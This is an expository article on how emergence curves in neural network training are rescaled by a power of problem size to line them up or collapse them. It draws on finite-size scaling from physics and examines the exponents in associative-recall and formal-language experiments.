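# Collapsing emergence curves by rescaling with a power of problem size, and what the fitted exponent shows

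## Sudden improvement, problem size and the rescaled axis

A neural network learns over many training steps, each of which slightly adjusts its internal numbers in response to a small batch of examples. On many tasks performance improves a little with almost every step, but on others it stays near guessing for most of training and then climbs within a short stretch. An emergence curve is a plot of performance against training steps or amount of data that has this second shape. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) lists cases in transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on tasks as different as learning a grammar and filling in missing entries of a matrix.

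When such a task is made larger, the rise often comes later, and the delay can follow a regular law. Dividing the horizontal axis by a suitable power of the task's size then lines up the rises from different sizes. Many researchers treat the best-fitting power as a clue to how the network learns the task.

### One task at three sizes

In a memory task called associative recall, a network reads a list of key-value pairs, then sees one of the keys again and has to answer with the matching value. A longer list makes the task harder without changing what the network has to do. Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, trained small transformers on lists of different lengths. Accuracy stayed low for a long time, then rose steeply, and the rise came later for longer lists. The wait before the rise grew roughly as the number of pairs to the power 2.25, so doubling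 the list multiplied the wait by about 4.8.

Suppose accuracy on lists of 16 pairs starts to rise sharply at step 10,000. Under the same law, the rise starts at about step 47,600 for 32 pairs and about step 226,000 for 64. Plotted together, the three curves are each flat at first and then rise, with the curves for longer lists farther to the right.

The problem size here is the number of pairs. Increasing it makes the task larger without changing the kind of task. Problem size is different from network size, which tends to have the opposite effect. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* that larger language models learn a given task earlier on average.

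The control variable is the quantity on the horizontal axis, in this case training steps. The term comes from physics, where the control variable is often temperature.

The transition point is the value of the control variable at which fast improvement begins, under a stated rule for finding it. There is no standard rule. Zucchet and colleagues take the time at which accuracy reaches 5%, a threshold they call arbitrary. Baherwani and colleagues look for the first saved copy of the model whose most likely next token (a word or piece of a word) is the right one, and place the transition halfway between that copy and the one before it. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, look for the sharpest bend in the curve. For a performance measure f and a chosen distance Δ, they pick the step t that maximises

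[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)],

which is the gain just after t minus the gain just before it.

These rules can place the transition at different steps on the same curve and give different estimates of how fast it moves with problem size. The improvement takes place over a range of steps, the transition window. A rule based on the start of the window will give the same estimate as one based on its middle only if the window is very narrow or widens in the same proportion as the delay. The transition point also varies by chance between training runs, so a single run gives only one of a spread of possible values. Baherwani and colleagues compared ten training runs at each of several model sizes, with different random starting values, and found that the same ability appeared at widely different times. In some of the smaller models it never appeared.

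An order parameter is a measurement that tracks the structure whose formation is thought to cause a transition. When a liquid freezes, physicists can measure how regularly the particles line up with their neighbours. Chen and colleagues used a similar measurement for BERT, a language model that learns by filling in masked words. They measured how well parts of the network link each word to the words grammatically related to it. This measure rose sharply first, followed by scores on a grammar test. The formation of these links may be why the network got more of the test right.

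### Training steps as a measure of data

Some emergence curves have training steps on the horizontal axis and others have the amount of data. The two are equivalent if every batch is fresh. With B examples per batch, a network has seen B × t examples after t steps, with almost no repeats. Converting steps to examples therefore multiplies every value on the axis by B without changing the curve's shape. Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2025) rely on this equivalence in *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, whose experiment on a formal language is the central case below. They generate new sentences at every iteration, keep the step size constant, and treat a plot against iterations as a plot against data.

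The equivalence breaks down when a network trains repeatedly on a limited set of examples, because steps then accumulate while the data stay the same. Such training can produce grokking, in which performance on unseen examples improves long after the network has fitted its training examples. Lubana and colleagues set grokking aside in the 2024 version of their paper because, with fresh data, there is no separate training set to memorise. Repetition within the data also changes when the transition occurs. In the recall task, Zucchet and colleagues brought it forward by a factor of about two by making certain queries more frequent, and by a factor of about four by repeating the relevant key within a list.

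### Whether the metric produces the jump

Some researchers doubt that abilities appear suddenly as models grow. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, that the jump comes from the scoring. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and only answers with all L tokens right earn a point, the score is roughly p to the power L. For long answers, that stays near zero while p climbs steadily, then rises sharply. They found that over 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two all-or-nothing metrics, and that jumps in GPT-3's arithmetic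 became smooth slopes once partly right answers earned credit. This explains some cases but not others. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found that results on two collections of exam questions stayed at chance until the model's general prediction error fell to about 2.2. The turn appeared in accuracy and also in the probability of the correct choice, which is continuous. (A third measure, the Brier score, turned at the same place but had already been drifting before it.) Chen and colleagues found that BERT's transitions remain under continuous metrics, and Baherwani and colleagues saw the probability of the correct token itself jump between neighbouring saved copies. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) complicate both positions in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. They found that runs differing only in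 their random seed fall into a successful and an unsuccessful cluster, even under a continuous loss, so a jump between model sizes can reflect a gradual rise in the chance of success. Averages can also hide jumps, and *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) documents many separate ones beneath a smooth overall loss curve. A survey from November 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, accepts the metric explanation for some of the reported cases but rejects it as a general account.

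The choice of metric can affect the measured delay even when the jump is real. Suppose larger versions of a task also require longer answers. A model that gets each token right 90% of the time, independently, gets a five-token answer entirely right 59% of the time and a twenty-token answer 12% of the time. An all-or-nothing score would then shift the larger task's curve to the right even if per-token accuracy were the same for both sizes.

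### Power laws on logarithmic axes

In a power law, one quantity is proportional to another raised to a fixed power. For emergence curves the law is

T = c × N^a,

where T is the transition point and N the problem size. The power a is the shift exponent. The constant c is the prefactor, and it fixes where the transition actually falls. If the task becomes four times as large, the wait becomes twice as long with an exponent of one half, eight times as long with three halves and sixteen times as long with two. The prefactor makes no difference to these ratios. Halve it, and every version of the task takes half as long.

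Taking logarithms of both sides gives

log T = log c + a × log N,

which is the equation of a straight line. On axes where equal distances stand for equal ratios, a power law is therefore a straight line with slope a, and a change of prefactor moves the line up or down without tilting it. In the recall example 16, 32 and 64 lie at equal distances along such an axis, and so do 10,000, 47,600 and 226,000.

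A line that looks straight over a short range is weak evidence of a power law. Zucchet and colleagues also studied a simplified model that they could solve approximately on paper, and their formula for the length of its flat stretch contains a logarithm as well as a power. A pure power law still fitted the simulated lengths with an R² of 0.999, where 1 is a perfect fit. The slope fitted over a limited range is called an effective exponent, whatever the true law is.

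### The rescaling procedure

The procedure for finding the exponent from whole curves has three steps.

1. Train the same kind of network on several sizes of the task and plot an emergence curve for each.
2. Divide every value on the horizontal axis by that task's size raised to a trial power.
3. Vary the trial power, and keep the one that lines the curves up best.

With the illustrative figures from the recall task, the transition points move as follows.

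| Trial power | 16 pairs | 32 pairs | 64 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39.1 | 46.5 | 55.2 |
| 2.25 | 19.5 | 19.5 | 19.5 |
| 2.5 | 9.8 | 8.2 | 6.9 |

If the power is too small, the curves for larger tasks stay to the right of those for smaller tasks, and if it is too large, they move to the left of them. With a power of 2.25, all three curves line up at 19.5 on the rescaled axis, and this value is the prefactor. Real curves are noisier and never line up this closely.

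If the transition points coincide after rescaling, the curves are aligned, though they may differ everywhere else. The curves collapse only if they match along their whole length, including the flat part, the steepness of the rise and whatever comes after it. Collapse is the stronger finding, and alignment alone does not establish it.

The method comes from statistical physics, where it is called finite-size scaling. Physicists can simulate only small systems, so they infer how very large ones behave from the way curves change with size. *Localization renormalization and quantum Hall systems* (2023) credits the theory to Fisher and Barber, who worked on films of finite thickness. Bhattacharjee and Seno, in *A Measure of data-collapse for scaling*, trace data collapse further back, to Rushbrooke's observation that curves from many simple systems could fall on a single curve.

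*autoScale.py* (Melchert, 2009) includes an example from percolation, the study of how randomly placed pieces join up. Each site of a square grid is occupied with probability p, and the order parameter is the share of sites in the largest connected cluster. At low p there are only small clusters. Around the percolation threshold they join into one that holds a sizeable share of the sites, and this happens over a narrower range of p on larger grids. Melchert simulated grids with sides of 128, 256 and 512 sites and used a program to adjust the threshold and two exponents until the curves collapsed onto one another. The fitted exponent for the horizontal axis was 0.748, with an error of 0.007, compared with an exact value of 0.75.

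The analogy with learning curves is looser than the shared vocabulary suggests. In the percolation example, the threshold approaches a fixed value as the grid grows. The analysis subtracts that value and then rescales the difference, so the exponent describes how the transition narrows. A learning transition that follows the power law above keeps moving to the right as the task grows. Researchers therefore divide the axis by a power of problem size without subtracting a threshold first, and their exponent describes how the transition moves. Melchert could also check the result against exact theory, which is seldom possible for a neural network.

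### Prediction and explanation

Researchers can use the exponent to extrapolate from small versions of a task to one they have not yet run. In the recall example, the forecast for 128 pairs is 19.5 × 128^2.25, or about 1.1 million steps. Such a forecast also requires the prefactor, and it is properly tested on a size left out of the fit. An effective exponent is enough, even without a known mechanism, provided that the new size is not too far from the old ones and nothing else in the training changes. Even a change of optimizer can matter. When Zucchet and colleagues replaced Adam, the usual rule for updating a network, with a simpler one, transitions came later and depended more strongly on the difficulty of the task.

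The other reason is to explain how the network learns, using the exponent as evidence. Besides finding a close fit, someone has to derive the exponent from a proposed mechanism, preferably before measuring it, and show that rival mechanisms would give a different value. In the simplified model of Zucchet and colleagues, the network must learn which item in a sequence matters and what to do with it, and progress on each speeds up the other. From this they derived that the flat stretch grows, apart from the logarithm, in proportion to the length of the sequence and to the square root of the number of dimensions in each item. The fitted exponents were 0.99 and 0.49, close to the derived 1 and 0.5. In a standard transformer on a more realistic version of the task, the fitted exponents were 0.80 and 1.29, so the derived values no longer held. A power law still fitted very well there, with an R²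 of 0.995, so it remained useful for forecasts within that set-up.

Interfering with the network can also provide direct evidence about mechanism. Baherwani and colleagues took attention patterns, which govern how much weight a transformer gives to each earlier token, from a model that had just acquired an ability and inserted them into the copy saved just before. The earlier copy then showed most of the missing performance. Chen and colleagues penalised BERT during training for attending to grammatical neighbours, and the later grammatical abilities did not develop. Neither experiment involved a shift exponent.

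## Why dividing by a power of problem size lines curves up

Rescaling works when problem size affects only the pace of learning. Write performance as M(t, N), where t is training time, in steps or examples, and N is problem size. In principle the curve could have a different shape for every N. The method assumes instead that

M(t, N) = g(t / N^a),

with the same function g for every size. If u stands for t / N^a, performance is simply g(u). N no longer appears, so a plot of performance against u gives one curve for all sizes.

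The function g can have any shape, including a plateau, a jump or several of each. Only the dependence on size has to follow a power law. Even so, the assumption is a strong one. Let u_m be the value of u at which g reaches some level m, such as 50% accuracy. A task of size N reaches that level at

t_m = u_m × N^a.

The exponent is the same at every level, and only the prefactor u_m varies. If a larger task takes twice as long to reach 50%, it must also take twice as long to reach 10% and 90%. Researchers can therefore test the assumption by measuring the shift exponent separately at several levels, without rescaling the curves.

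### A sideways shift

Taking the logarithm of the rescaled time gives

log(t / N^a) = log t − a log N.

On a logarithmic axis, dividing by N^a shifts the curve left by a·log N without changing its shape. If the assumption holds, the curves already have the same shape on that axis before rescaling, and each doubling of N shifts the curve right by the same distance, which is proportional to the exponent a.

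Suppose tasks of size 10,000, 20,000 and 40,000 have their transitions at 1,000, 1,414 and 2,000 steps.

| Size | Transition (steps) | Steps / size^0.5 | Steps / size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 0.100 |
| 20,000 | 1,414 | 10 | 0.071 |
| 40,000 | 2,000 | 10 | 0.050 |

With base-10 logarithms, each doubling of size moves the transition by 0.15, which is half the logarithm of 2. An exponent of one half cancels this shift exactly, while an exponent of 1 moves every curve twice as far as needed.

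### From alignment to collapse

The fact that all three transitions land on 10 shows only that the transition points line up. To justify the rescaling in their formal-language experiment, Lubana and colleagues assume that the transition point is proportional to a power of size and that performance at the transition is the same for every size. Under these assumptions, the rescaled curves meet at the transition point. Lubana and colleagues call this a collapse, but their argument doesn't show that the curves match anywhere else.

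The curves in the example could easily differ elsewhere. Suppose each rise lasts 200 steps, whatever the size of the task. Dividing steps by the square root of size makes the rises last 2, 1.41 and 1 units. All three start at 10, but the curve for the largest task is twice as steep as the one for the smallest.

Full collapse does occur in a puzzle that Monasson solves exactly in *Introduction to Phase Transitions in Random Optimization Problems* (2007). The puzzle has N unknowns, each equal to 0 or 1. Each equation fixes the value of one randomly chosen unknown, with 0 and 1 equally likely. The equations have a solution unless two of them give the same unknown different values.

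Among k equations there are about k²/2 pairs. The two equations in a pair concern the same unknown with probability 1/N, and if they do, they disagree half the time. The expected number of contradictions is therefore about k²/(4N), and the chance that there are none is about

exp(−k²/(4N)) = exp(−y²/4), where y = k/√N.

The numbers of equations and unknowns enter only through y. This is the scaling form with an exponent of one half, and here g is known. Monasson plotted results from simulations with 100 to 1,000 unknowns against y, and they fell on the predicted curve along its whole length.

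### Position and width

In this puzzle the chance of a solution falls from 90% to 10% as y goes from 0.65 to 3.03. With 10,000 unknowns, that is from 65 equations to 303, and with a million unknowns, from 649 to 3,035. With a million unknowns, the drop therefore starts at ten times as many equations and spans ten times as many. For any curve of the form g(t / N^a), the start and length of the drop grow by the same factor as N increases, because the drop starts and ends at fixed multiples of N^a.

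Mathematicians treat the position and width of a transition as separate problems. *Searching for (sharp) thresholds in random structures* (Perkins, 2024) surveys transitions in the probability that a large random object has some property. The position is the point at which the probability reaches one half, and the width is the range over which it goes from near 0 to near 1. A threshold is sharp if the width becomes negligible compared with the position as the object grows, and coarse otherwise. A pure g(t / N^a) collapse corresponds to a coarse threshold, since the ratio of width to position stays constant. According to Perkins, a threshold should be sharp unless the property depends on a few elements or on the presence of a small substructure. The coin-toss puzzle is such an exception, because a single contradictory pair is enough to rule out a solution. The width of a sharp threshold follows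 no general rule and depends on the details of the property.

These theorems do not carry over directly to emergence curves, because an emergence curve shows a network's performance rather than the probability of a property, but the distinction between position and width still applies. If a curve is averaged over several training runs, its width depends on both how long the rise takes in each run and how much the transition time varies between runs. For averaged curves to collapse, both normally have to grow in proportion to the delay.

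### Fixed thresholds and shrinking windows

When the threshold settles at a fixed value, as in Melchert's percolation example, the standard form of finite-size scaling is

M(x, N) = f((x − x_c) × N^(1/ν)),

where x_c is the threshold for an infinitely large system and ν is an exponent that describes the width. The value f(0) at the threshold is the same for every size. Away from it, a larger N has the same effect as a larger distance from x_c, so the window shrinks as N^(−1/ν).

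Altarelli, Monasson and colleagues (2008), in *A review of the Statistical Mechanics approach to Random Optimization Problems*, illustrate this with points placed at random on a sphere in N dimensions. The control variable x is the number of points divided by N, the threshold is 2, and ν is also 2. In their limiting formula, the probability that all the points lie in the same half of the space falls from 90% to 10% as x rises from about 1.82 to 2.18 when N is 100, and from about 1.98 to 2.02 when N is 10,000.

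Random graphs have the same kind of transition. Take n nodes with no links and add links between randomly chosen pairs. *The Birth of the Giant Component*, by Janson, Knuth and colleagues, recounts Erdős and Rényi's finding that the graph's structure changes at about n/2 links. Below that number, the largest cluster has on the order of log n nodes. At n/2 links, it has on the order of n^(2/3) nodes. Above n/2, a single giant cluster contains a fixed share of all the nodes.

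If c is the average number of links at each node, which is twice the number of links divided by n, the share γ in the giant cluster satisfies

1 − γ = exp(−cγ).

Monasson derives this equation by adding one more node to the graph. The new node stays outside the giant cluster only if all its neighbours are outside, and in a very large graph one extra node should not change the giant cluster's share of the nodes. Solving the equation puts 31% of the nodes in the giant cluster at 0.6 links per node, 50% at about 0.69 and 80% at 1. The equation does not include the number of nodes, so the curves for graphs of a hundred thousand and a million nodes nearly coincide at these values. They also nearly coincide well below 0.5 links per node, where the share is close to zero in both.

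The curves differ near 0.5 links per node, in the critical window where each one turns from flat to rising. *On the Critical Window for Adaptable 2-Colorability* (Snow, 2026) gives the window's relative width as n^(−1/3), a result due to Bollobás. This is on the order of n^(2/3) links. Leaving out constant factors, the window covers 100 links around 500 in a graph of 1,000 nodes, and 10,000 links around 500,000 in a graph of a million. The turn becomes sharper as the graph grows, but the slope after it does not keep increasing. According to Janson and colleagues, each new link just above the threshold adds about four nodes to the giant cluster, whatever the size of the graph.

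A form that covers all these cases has one exponent for position and another for width:

M(t, N) = h((t − c × N^a) / N^b).

| System | Control variable | Position grows as | Width grows as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin-toss equations | number of equations | N^(1/2) | N^(1/2) |
| Points in half a space | number of points | N | N^(1/2) |
| Random graph | number of links | N | N^(2/3) |

Dividing the control variable by N^a aligns the transitions in all three systems, but it collapses the whole curve only in the first, where a and b are equal. For the random graph, dividing the number of links by n gives a plot against links per node, in which the bend sharpens as n grows. Someone who looked only at alignment would find an exponent of 1 and miss the exponent of 2/3 that describes how the transition's width grows, measured in links.

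### Rescaling the vertical axis

Sometimes the heights of the curves also depend on size. Bhattacharjee and Seno therefore define scaling by a more general formula, which in the present notation is

M(t, N) = N^d × g(t / N^a).

To get a single curve, one now has to divide performance by N^d as well as time by N^a. This requires the heights, like the delay, to follow a power law in N.

Theory gives the second exponent for some systems, including the random graph. Inside the critical window, the largest cluster has on the order of n^(2/3) nodes, so its share of the graph falls as n^(−1/3). Stretching the horizontal axis around the threshold lines up the bends but leaves the curves for larger graphs lower. Multiplying the share by n^(1/3) corrects this. *Evolution of scale-free random graphs* applies the same method to networks in which a few nodes have very many links. It takes the power of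 network size from theory, then tests the collapse with simulations.

Monasson shows that a vertical factor can be necessary. In a harder version of the equation puzzle, each equation says whether two unknowns are equal or different, so the equations are the links of a random graph. A scaling function of the distance from the threshold could not reproduce the known behaviour on both sides of it. The formula needed an additional term, equivalent to multiplying the probability of a solution by N^(1/12). This factor is easy to miss in simulations because it changes by only about 21% between 100 and 1,000 unknowns.

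The vertical exponent usually has no such derivation for a neural network. Lubana and colleagues compare their network with a percolation model whose order parameter is the share of nodes in the largest cluster. They cannot measure that share inside the network, so they use substitutes such as accuracy. If a substitute equals the true order parameter times a power of problem size, dividing by that power restores the collapse. They conclude that if such a division makes the curves collapse, one can be confident that the transition point follows the expected law.

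That is too confident if the vertical exponent is free, because the two exponents can compensate for each other. Suppose that over the measured range performance rises as a power of rescaled time,

M = k × (t / N^a)^r.

Now divide time by N^s, where s is the wrong exponent. The same performance is

M = k × (t / N^s)^r × N^(r(s − a)).

Dividing performance by N^(r(s − a)) removes the last factor, and the curves collapse perfectly. This works for any value of s, as long as the vertical exponent changes with it. For example, if the true exponent is one half and performance is proportional to time, a horizontal exponent of 1 with a vertical exponent of one half collapses the curves equally well.

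Only a bend in the curve, such as the point where the plateau ends, can show whether the horizontal exponent is right. Vertical rescaling cannot move a bend sideways, so the bends line up only if that exponent is correct. A fixed floor or ceiling also helps, because it rules out vertical rescaling. If every size starts at a chance level of 10% and ends at 100%, dividing the vertical values by a power of size would give each size a different floor and ceiling.

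The formal-language experiment shows this ambiguity. One of its measures is the average probability that the network gives to a valid property when it generates sentences freely. With the vertical axis rescaled, Lubana and colleagues found that the exponent giving the best collapse could be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.0. Without vertical rescaling, 0.5 aligned the transition points better. The plot without vertical rescaling is better evidence about the position of the transition points, although it shows only that they align.

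Physicists have run into the same problem. *Avalanche Spatial Structure and Multivariable Scaling Functions* (2011) examines the sizes, heights and widths of avalanches, which are sudden bursts of movement in a slowly driven system. The collapse of the sizes depends only on a combination of two exponents, so large changes in the two mostly cancel and the plots look much the same. The collapse of the widths depends on just one of the exponents, so it can be used to separate them. *Data collapse in the critical region using finite-size scaling with subleading corrections* warns more generally that data "can sometimes be shoehorned into collapse with *incorrect* parameters".

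Some vertical rescalings use a measured value instead of a fitted power. In *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) compared networks of different sizes, so N was network size, not problem size. They divided training time by each network's total training time, which they had set as a power of its size. They also subtracted an estimate of the error that no amount of training would remove, then divided the remaining error by its value at the end of training.

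All the curves then end at the same point by construction, so their agreement there is not evidence. Qiu and colleagues measured the spread between curves during the rest of training. With a constant learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the network), this spread was about as large as the spread between runs of one network with different random seeds. The collapse was also sensitive to the horizontal exponent. For networks trained on chess games, raising it from 1.02 to 1.2 made the trend in final error only slightly worse, but the curves visibly no longer lined up.

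### What one power cannot absorb

Suppose every network needs 500 steps of preparation, regardless of problem size. The transitions in the earlier example then move to 1,500, 1,914 and 2,500 steps. Dividing by the square root of size now gives 15, 13.5 and 12.5, although the size-dependent part of the delay still has an exponent of exactly one half. A smaller exponent brings the three values closer together but underestimates the true exponent, and no exponent makes all three coincide.

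The reason is that division by N^a moves a curve by a fixed distance on a logarithmic axis, and adding 500 steps does not. It moves early events much farther than late ones. The remedy is to subtract the delay before dividing. With a delay d, the law becomes

T = d + c × N^a = c × N^a × (1 + (d/c) × N^(−a)),

so the relative error from ignoring d shrinks as size grows, but it can shrink slowly. In the example the delay adds 50% to the transition point at size 10,000 and still adds 5% at a size of one million.

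Learning in two stages causes a problem that is harder to fix. In the formal-language experiment, Lubana and colleagues report that some measures rise twice. The time of the first large rise does not seem to depend on the number of properties in the language, while the time of the later one is proportional to the square root of that number. In their standard set-up, the first rise comes at about 1,000 steps. Dividing by the square root of the number of properties moves it to 8.2 for their smallest language, with 14,800 properties, and to 5.1 for their largest, with 38,800. Rescaling therefore lines up the later rises but spreads out the early ones, which were aligned before.

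No other exponent can align both rises, because the distance between them on a logarithmic axis grows with problem size, and a sideways shift doesn't change that distance. A single power can describe only one rise at a time, so a researcher has to say which one the exponent refers to.

There is an exception when both axes are rescaled and the early stage is itself a power law. On log-log axes, the early part of every curve then lies on the same straight line, and a suitable pair of rescalings slides each curve along that line, so the early parts stay together while the later bends align. *Implicit bias produces neural scaling laws in learning curves* (2025) reports learning curves in which only the late part depends on the amount of data. For large amounts of data, these curves collapse when both axes are divided by their values at the lowest error.

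Multiplying or dividing can't remove an added constant, so a constant offset in the error causes the same kind of problem on the vertical axis as a constant delay does on the horizontal axis. Qiu and colleagues show that if the subtraction leaves such an offset, no choice of training length can make the curves collapse exactly.

Even where the scaling form is right, it is usually exact only in the limit of large sizes and needs corrections at smaller ones. In the coin-toss puzzle, the limiting curve gives a 36.8% chance of a solution at y = 2. When the number of equations varies randomly around its average, Monasson's exact formula gives 40.3% with 100 unknowns and 37.2% with 10,000. *High-Precision Simulations of the Parity Conserving Directed Percolation Universality Class* (2025) calls missing knowledge of such corrections the main problem in analysing critical phenomena. *Computational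 Studies of Quantum Spin Systems* (2011) gives an example from the Ising model, a standard model of a magnet. The curves for grids with sides of 64 to 512 collapsed very well close to the threshold, but including sides of 32 made the fit marginally unacceptable.

The scaling may also not follow a power law. When Bhattacharjee and Seno tried their method on a quantity that grows with the logarithm of system size, they got a good collapse only after replacing the powers with logarithms.

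## The formal-language experiment and its exponents

Lubana and colleagues trained small transformers on an artificial language they designed, so they could enlarge one part without changing the rest. A grammar sets the word order, and type constraints determine which words can occur together.

### The language

The grammar generates random sentences, each with a subject phrase and a verb phrase. In 40% of cases the verb phrase is a linking verb followed by a description, as in "the man is tall". In another 40% it is a verb with a preposition and an object, as in "the man walked to the library". In the remaining 20% it is two verb phrases joined by a conjunction, each generated by the same rules. Sentences range from 4 tokens to an imposed limit of 75. The English sentences here are analogies, since the grammar's words are numbered symbols such as "subj5" and "descriptor1496".

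The standard version of the language has 900 entities, which can be subjects or objects, and 18,000 properties, which can describe them. Both are divided into 10 separate classes, each with 90 entities and 1,800 properties. One class might correspond to humans, with "man" and "lawyer" among its entities and "tall" among its properties. Every property of a class is valid for every entity in it.

In the training data, however, each entity appears with a random 15% of its class's properties, or about 270. The other 1,530 count as correct in tests, although they never appear in a training sentence about that entity. The network can still infer that they are valid, because any two entities of the same class share about 40 properties in the training data (0.15 × 0.15 × 1,800), while entities of different classes share none.

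Descriptive sentences give an entity a property, and relative sentences connect a subject to an object through a verb. The language has 200 verbs, however many properties it has.

### Training and measurement

The network is a small GPT-style transformer with two layers and two attention heads in each. It learns to predict the next token, training on batches of 128 newly generated sentences. A full run lasts 100,000 iterations, or 12.8 million sentences. Lubana and colleagues averaged their results over three random seeds, and the transitions came at similar points in training for each seed. They tested the network on 1,000 random strings at a time.

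The training data mix three tasks. In free generation (80% of the data), the network produces a sentence from scratch. In unscrambling (10%), it receives the words of a sentence in random order and has to restore the original. In conditional generation (10%), it receives a few words and has to write a valid sentence that contains them.

For free generation, a parser checks whether the sentences are grammatical, and type checks test whether their words may go together. The descriptive type check covers entities and their properties, the relative one covers subjects, verbs and objects, and an overall check covers all the constraints. For unscrambling, the researchers scored exact matches, the share of tokens in the right place, and exact matches on descriptive sentences alone. They identified descriptive sentences by length, since 94% of sentences with six tokens or fewer are descriptive.

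Four further measures apply to both free generation and unscrambling:

- **Average probability:** the probability that the network gives to a valid property as the next token.
- **Negative log-likelihood:** how improbable the network finds a whole valid sentence, so lower is better.
- **Normalised rank:** the property's place in the network's ordering of candidates, divided by the number of properties.
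- **Top-K:** how often the property ranks among the first K candidates, where K is the number of properties in a class.

### Three phases of learning

Lubana and colleagues call an ability emergent only if several tasks improve suddenly together and the improvement coincides with learning some regularity in the data. They use grammaticality and the type checks as order parameters for the two regularities they built in. Their earlier workshop paper, Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024), *The Concept Percolation Hypothesis*, found distinct phases of learning and proposed percolation as a qualitative explanation, so they had observed the phases before they developed the theory.

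In the first phase, the network learns the grammar. It starts to produce grammatical sentences after about 100 iterations, and the share of correctly placed tokens in unscrambling begins to rise at the same time. Otherwise it still does badly at unscrambling and conditional generation.

The second phase starts at about 1,000 iterations, when grammaticality first reaches its maximum. The relative type check jumps from almost zero to almost perfect, and the prediction error drops on all three tasks. Shortly afterwards, unscrambling and conditional generation improve suddenly, mainly on sentences that require only the grammar and the relative constraints. The descriptive type check also rises, but only to slightly above 10%. With ten equal classes, a network that puts a random property in the right place in a sentence is correct 10% of the time, so this rise requires hardly any knowledge of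 which properties go with which entities.

That knowledge comes in the third phase, at around 10,000 iterations. The descriptive type check rises from its plateau to 30–35%, growing roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of iterations. Unscrambling of descriptive sentences improves slightly later. This transition is a bend in the curve, much gentler than the jump in the second phase, and it is the one whose position depends on the number of properties.

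Lubana and colleagues argue that memory alone cannot explain a score of 30–35%. By iteration 10,000, the network has seen about 320,000 descriptive sentences, spread over 243,000 pairs of entity and property. If it has to see a pair four times to remember it, it can have learned about a third of these pairs, which is 5% of all valid ones. Adding 10% for guessing gives 15%, close to the score just before the climb. By the end of a run the network has seen each pair about 13 times, but remembering them all would still give a score of only 25%.

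This estimate assumes that the type check tests the network on randomly chosen pairs. In free generation the network produces the pairs itself, so it could score far higher than 25% by generating only pairs it had memorised. The likelihoods are better evidence that the network generalises. It assigned only very slightly lower likelihoods to sentences with randomly chosen valid pairs, about 85% of which never occurred in training, than to sentences with training pairs. At the point where both kinds of sentence suddenly became more likely, sentences that broke the type constraints became much less likely.

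### Changing the number of properties

The researchers varied the number of properties from 14,800 to 38,800 in steps of 1,600, which gives 16 versions of the language. They repeated the sweep with 1,800 entities instead of 900, and again with 2 classes instead of 10. A few runs crashed, and they left these out or showed them up to the crash. They left conditional generation out of the sweep because testing it lengthened a run from about 12 hours to four days, but they tested it at one other size, 27,600 properties, and saw the same order of events as at 18,000.

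The largest language has only 2.6 times as many properties as the smallest. Over this range, an exponent of one half delays the transition by a factor of 1.6, an exponent of three halves by 4.2 and an exponent of two by 6.9.

The number of properties did not affect when the model learned the grammar and the relative constraints. This is a useful control, because a general slowdown from a larger vocabulary would have delayed these too. In larger languages, the descriptive type check and the unscrambling of descriptive sentences improved later and reached lower values, but the curves kept much the same shape. For each measure, Lubana and colleagues looked for the power of the number of properties that best lined up the curves.

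| Task | Measure | Standard setting | 1,800 entities | 2 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free generation | Grammaticality, relative type check | no shift | no shift | no shift |
| Free generation | Descriptive and overall type checks | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Free generation | Average probability | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 |
| Free generation | Negative log-likelihood, rank, top-K | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
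| Unscrambling | Exact match, per-token accuracy, accuracy on descriptive sentences | 1.5 | about 2 | 1.5 |
| Unscrambling | Average probability | 1.5 | 1.5 to 2 | 1.5 |
| Unscrambling | Negative log-likelihood | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Unscrambling | Rank, top-K | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For average probability in free generation, the range narrows to about 0.5 in all three settings when the vertical axis is not rescaled. The rank and top-K results are approximate and apply only to the curves' inflection points. The table omits the early rise in the descriptive type check, which does not shift with size.

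Per-token accuracy is also weaker evidence than its clean exponent suggests. Lubana and colleagues included it as a stress test because it gives partial credit and doesn't measure whether the whole sentence makes sense. The exponent describes a later rise in accuracy that is visible only when they enlarge the plot, although the early rise is easy to see.

### Several exponents from the same runs

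All these exponents come from the same networks over the same training, but they depend on both the task and the measure. For average probability, the exponent is about 0.5 in free generation and 1.5 in unscrambling. Within unscrambling, it is 0.5 for rank, 1.5 for accuracy and 2 for negative log-likelihood. An exponent reported for unscrambling is therefore incomplete without the measure.

Rank and accuracy may differ because rank starts to improve when the network learns the classes, whereas accuracy starts to improve when it learns to use the input. A network that has learned an entity's class but cannot yet use the scrambled words can put the right property among the first 1,800 of 18,000 candidates. That is enough for the top-K measure, but the network gives the property a probability of only about 1 in 1,800. To unscramble the sentence, it has to put most of the probability on the one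 property that is actually in the input.

Negative log-likelihood also depends on probabilities, but it weights them differently. Raising a probability from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 improves it as much as raising one from 1 in 100 to certainty, though the first change barely affects the average probability. Negative log-likelihood also covers every word of the sentence.

If the curves fully collapsed, different weighting alone would not change the exponent. When performance is g(t / N^a), any fixed function of it, such as its logarithm or square, also depends only on t / N^a and gives the same exponent a. A single quantity whose curves collapse along their whole length therefore cannot give exponents of both 1.5 and 2. Either the measures reflect different parts of the learning process, or the shape of the curve changes with size.

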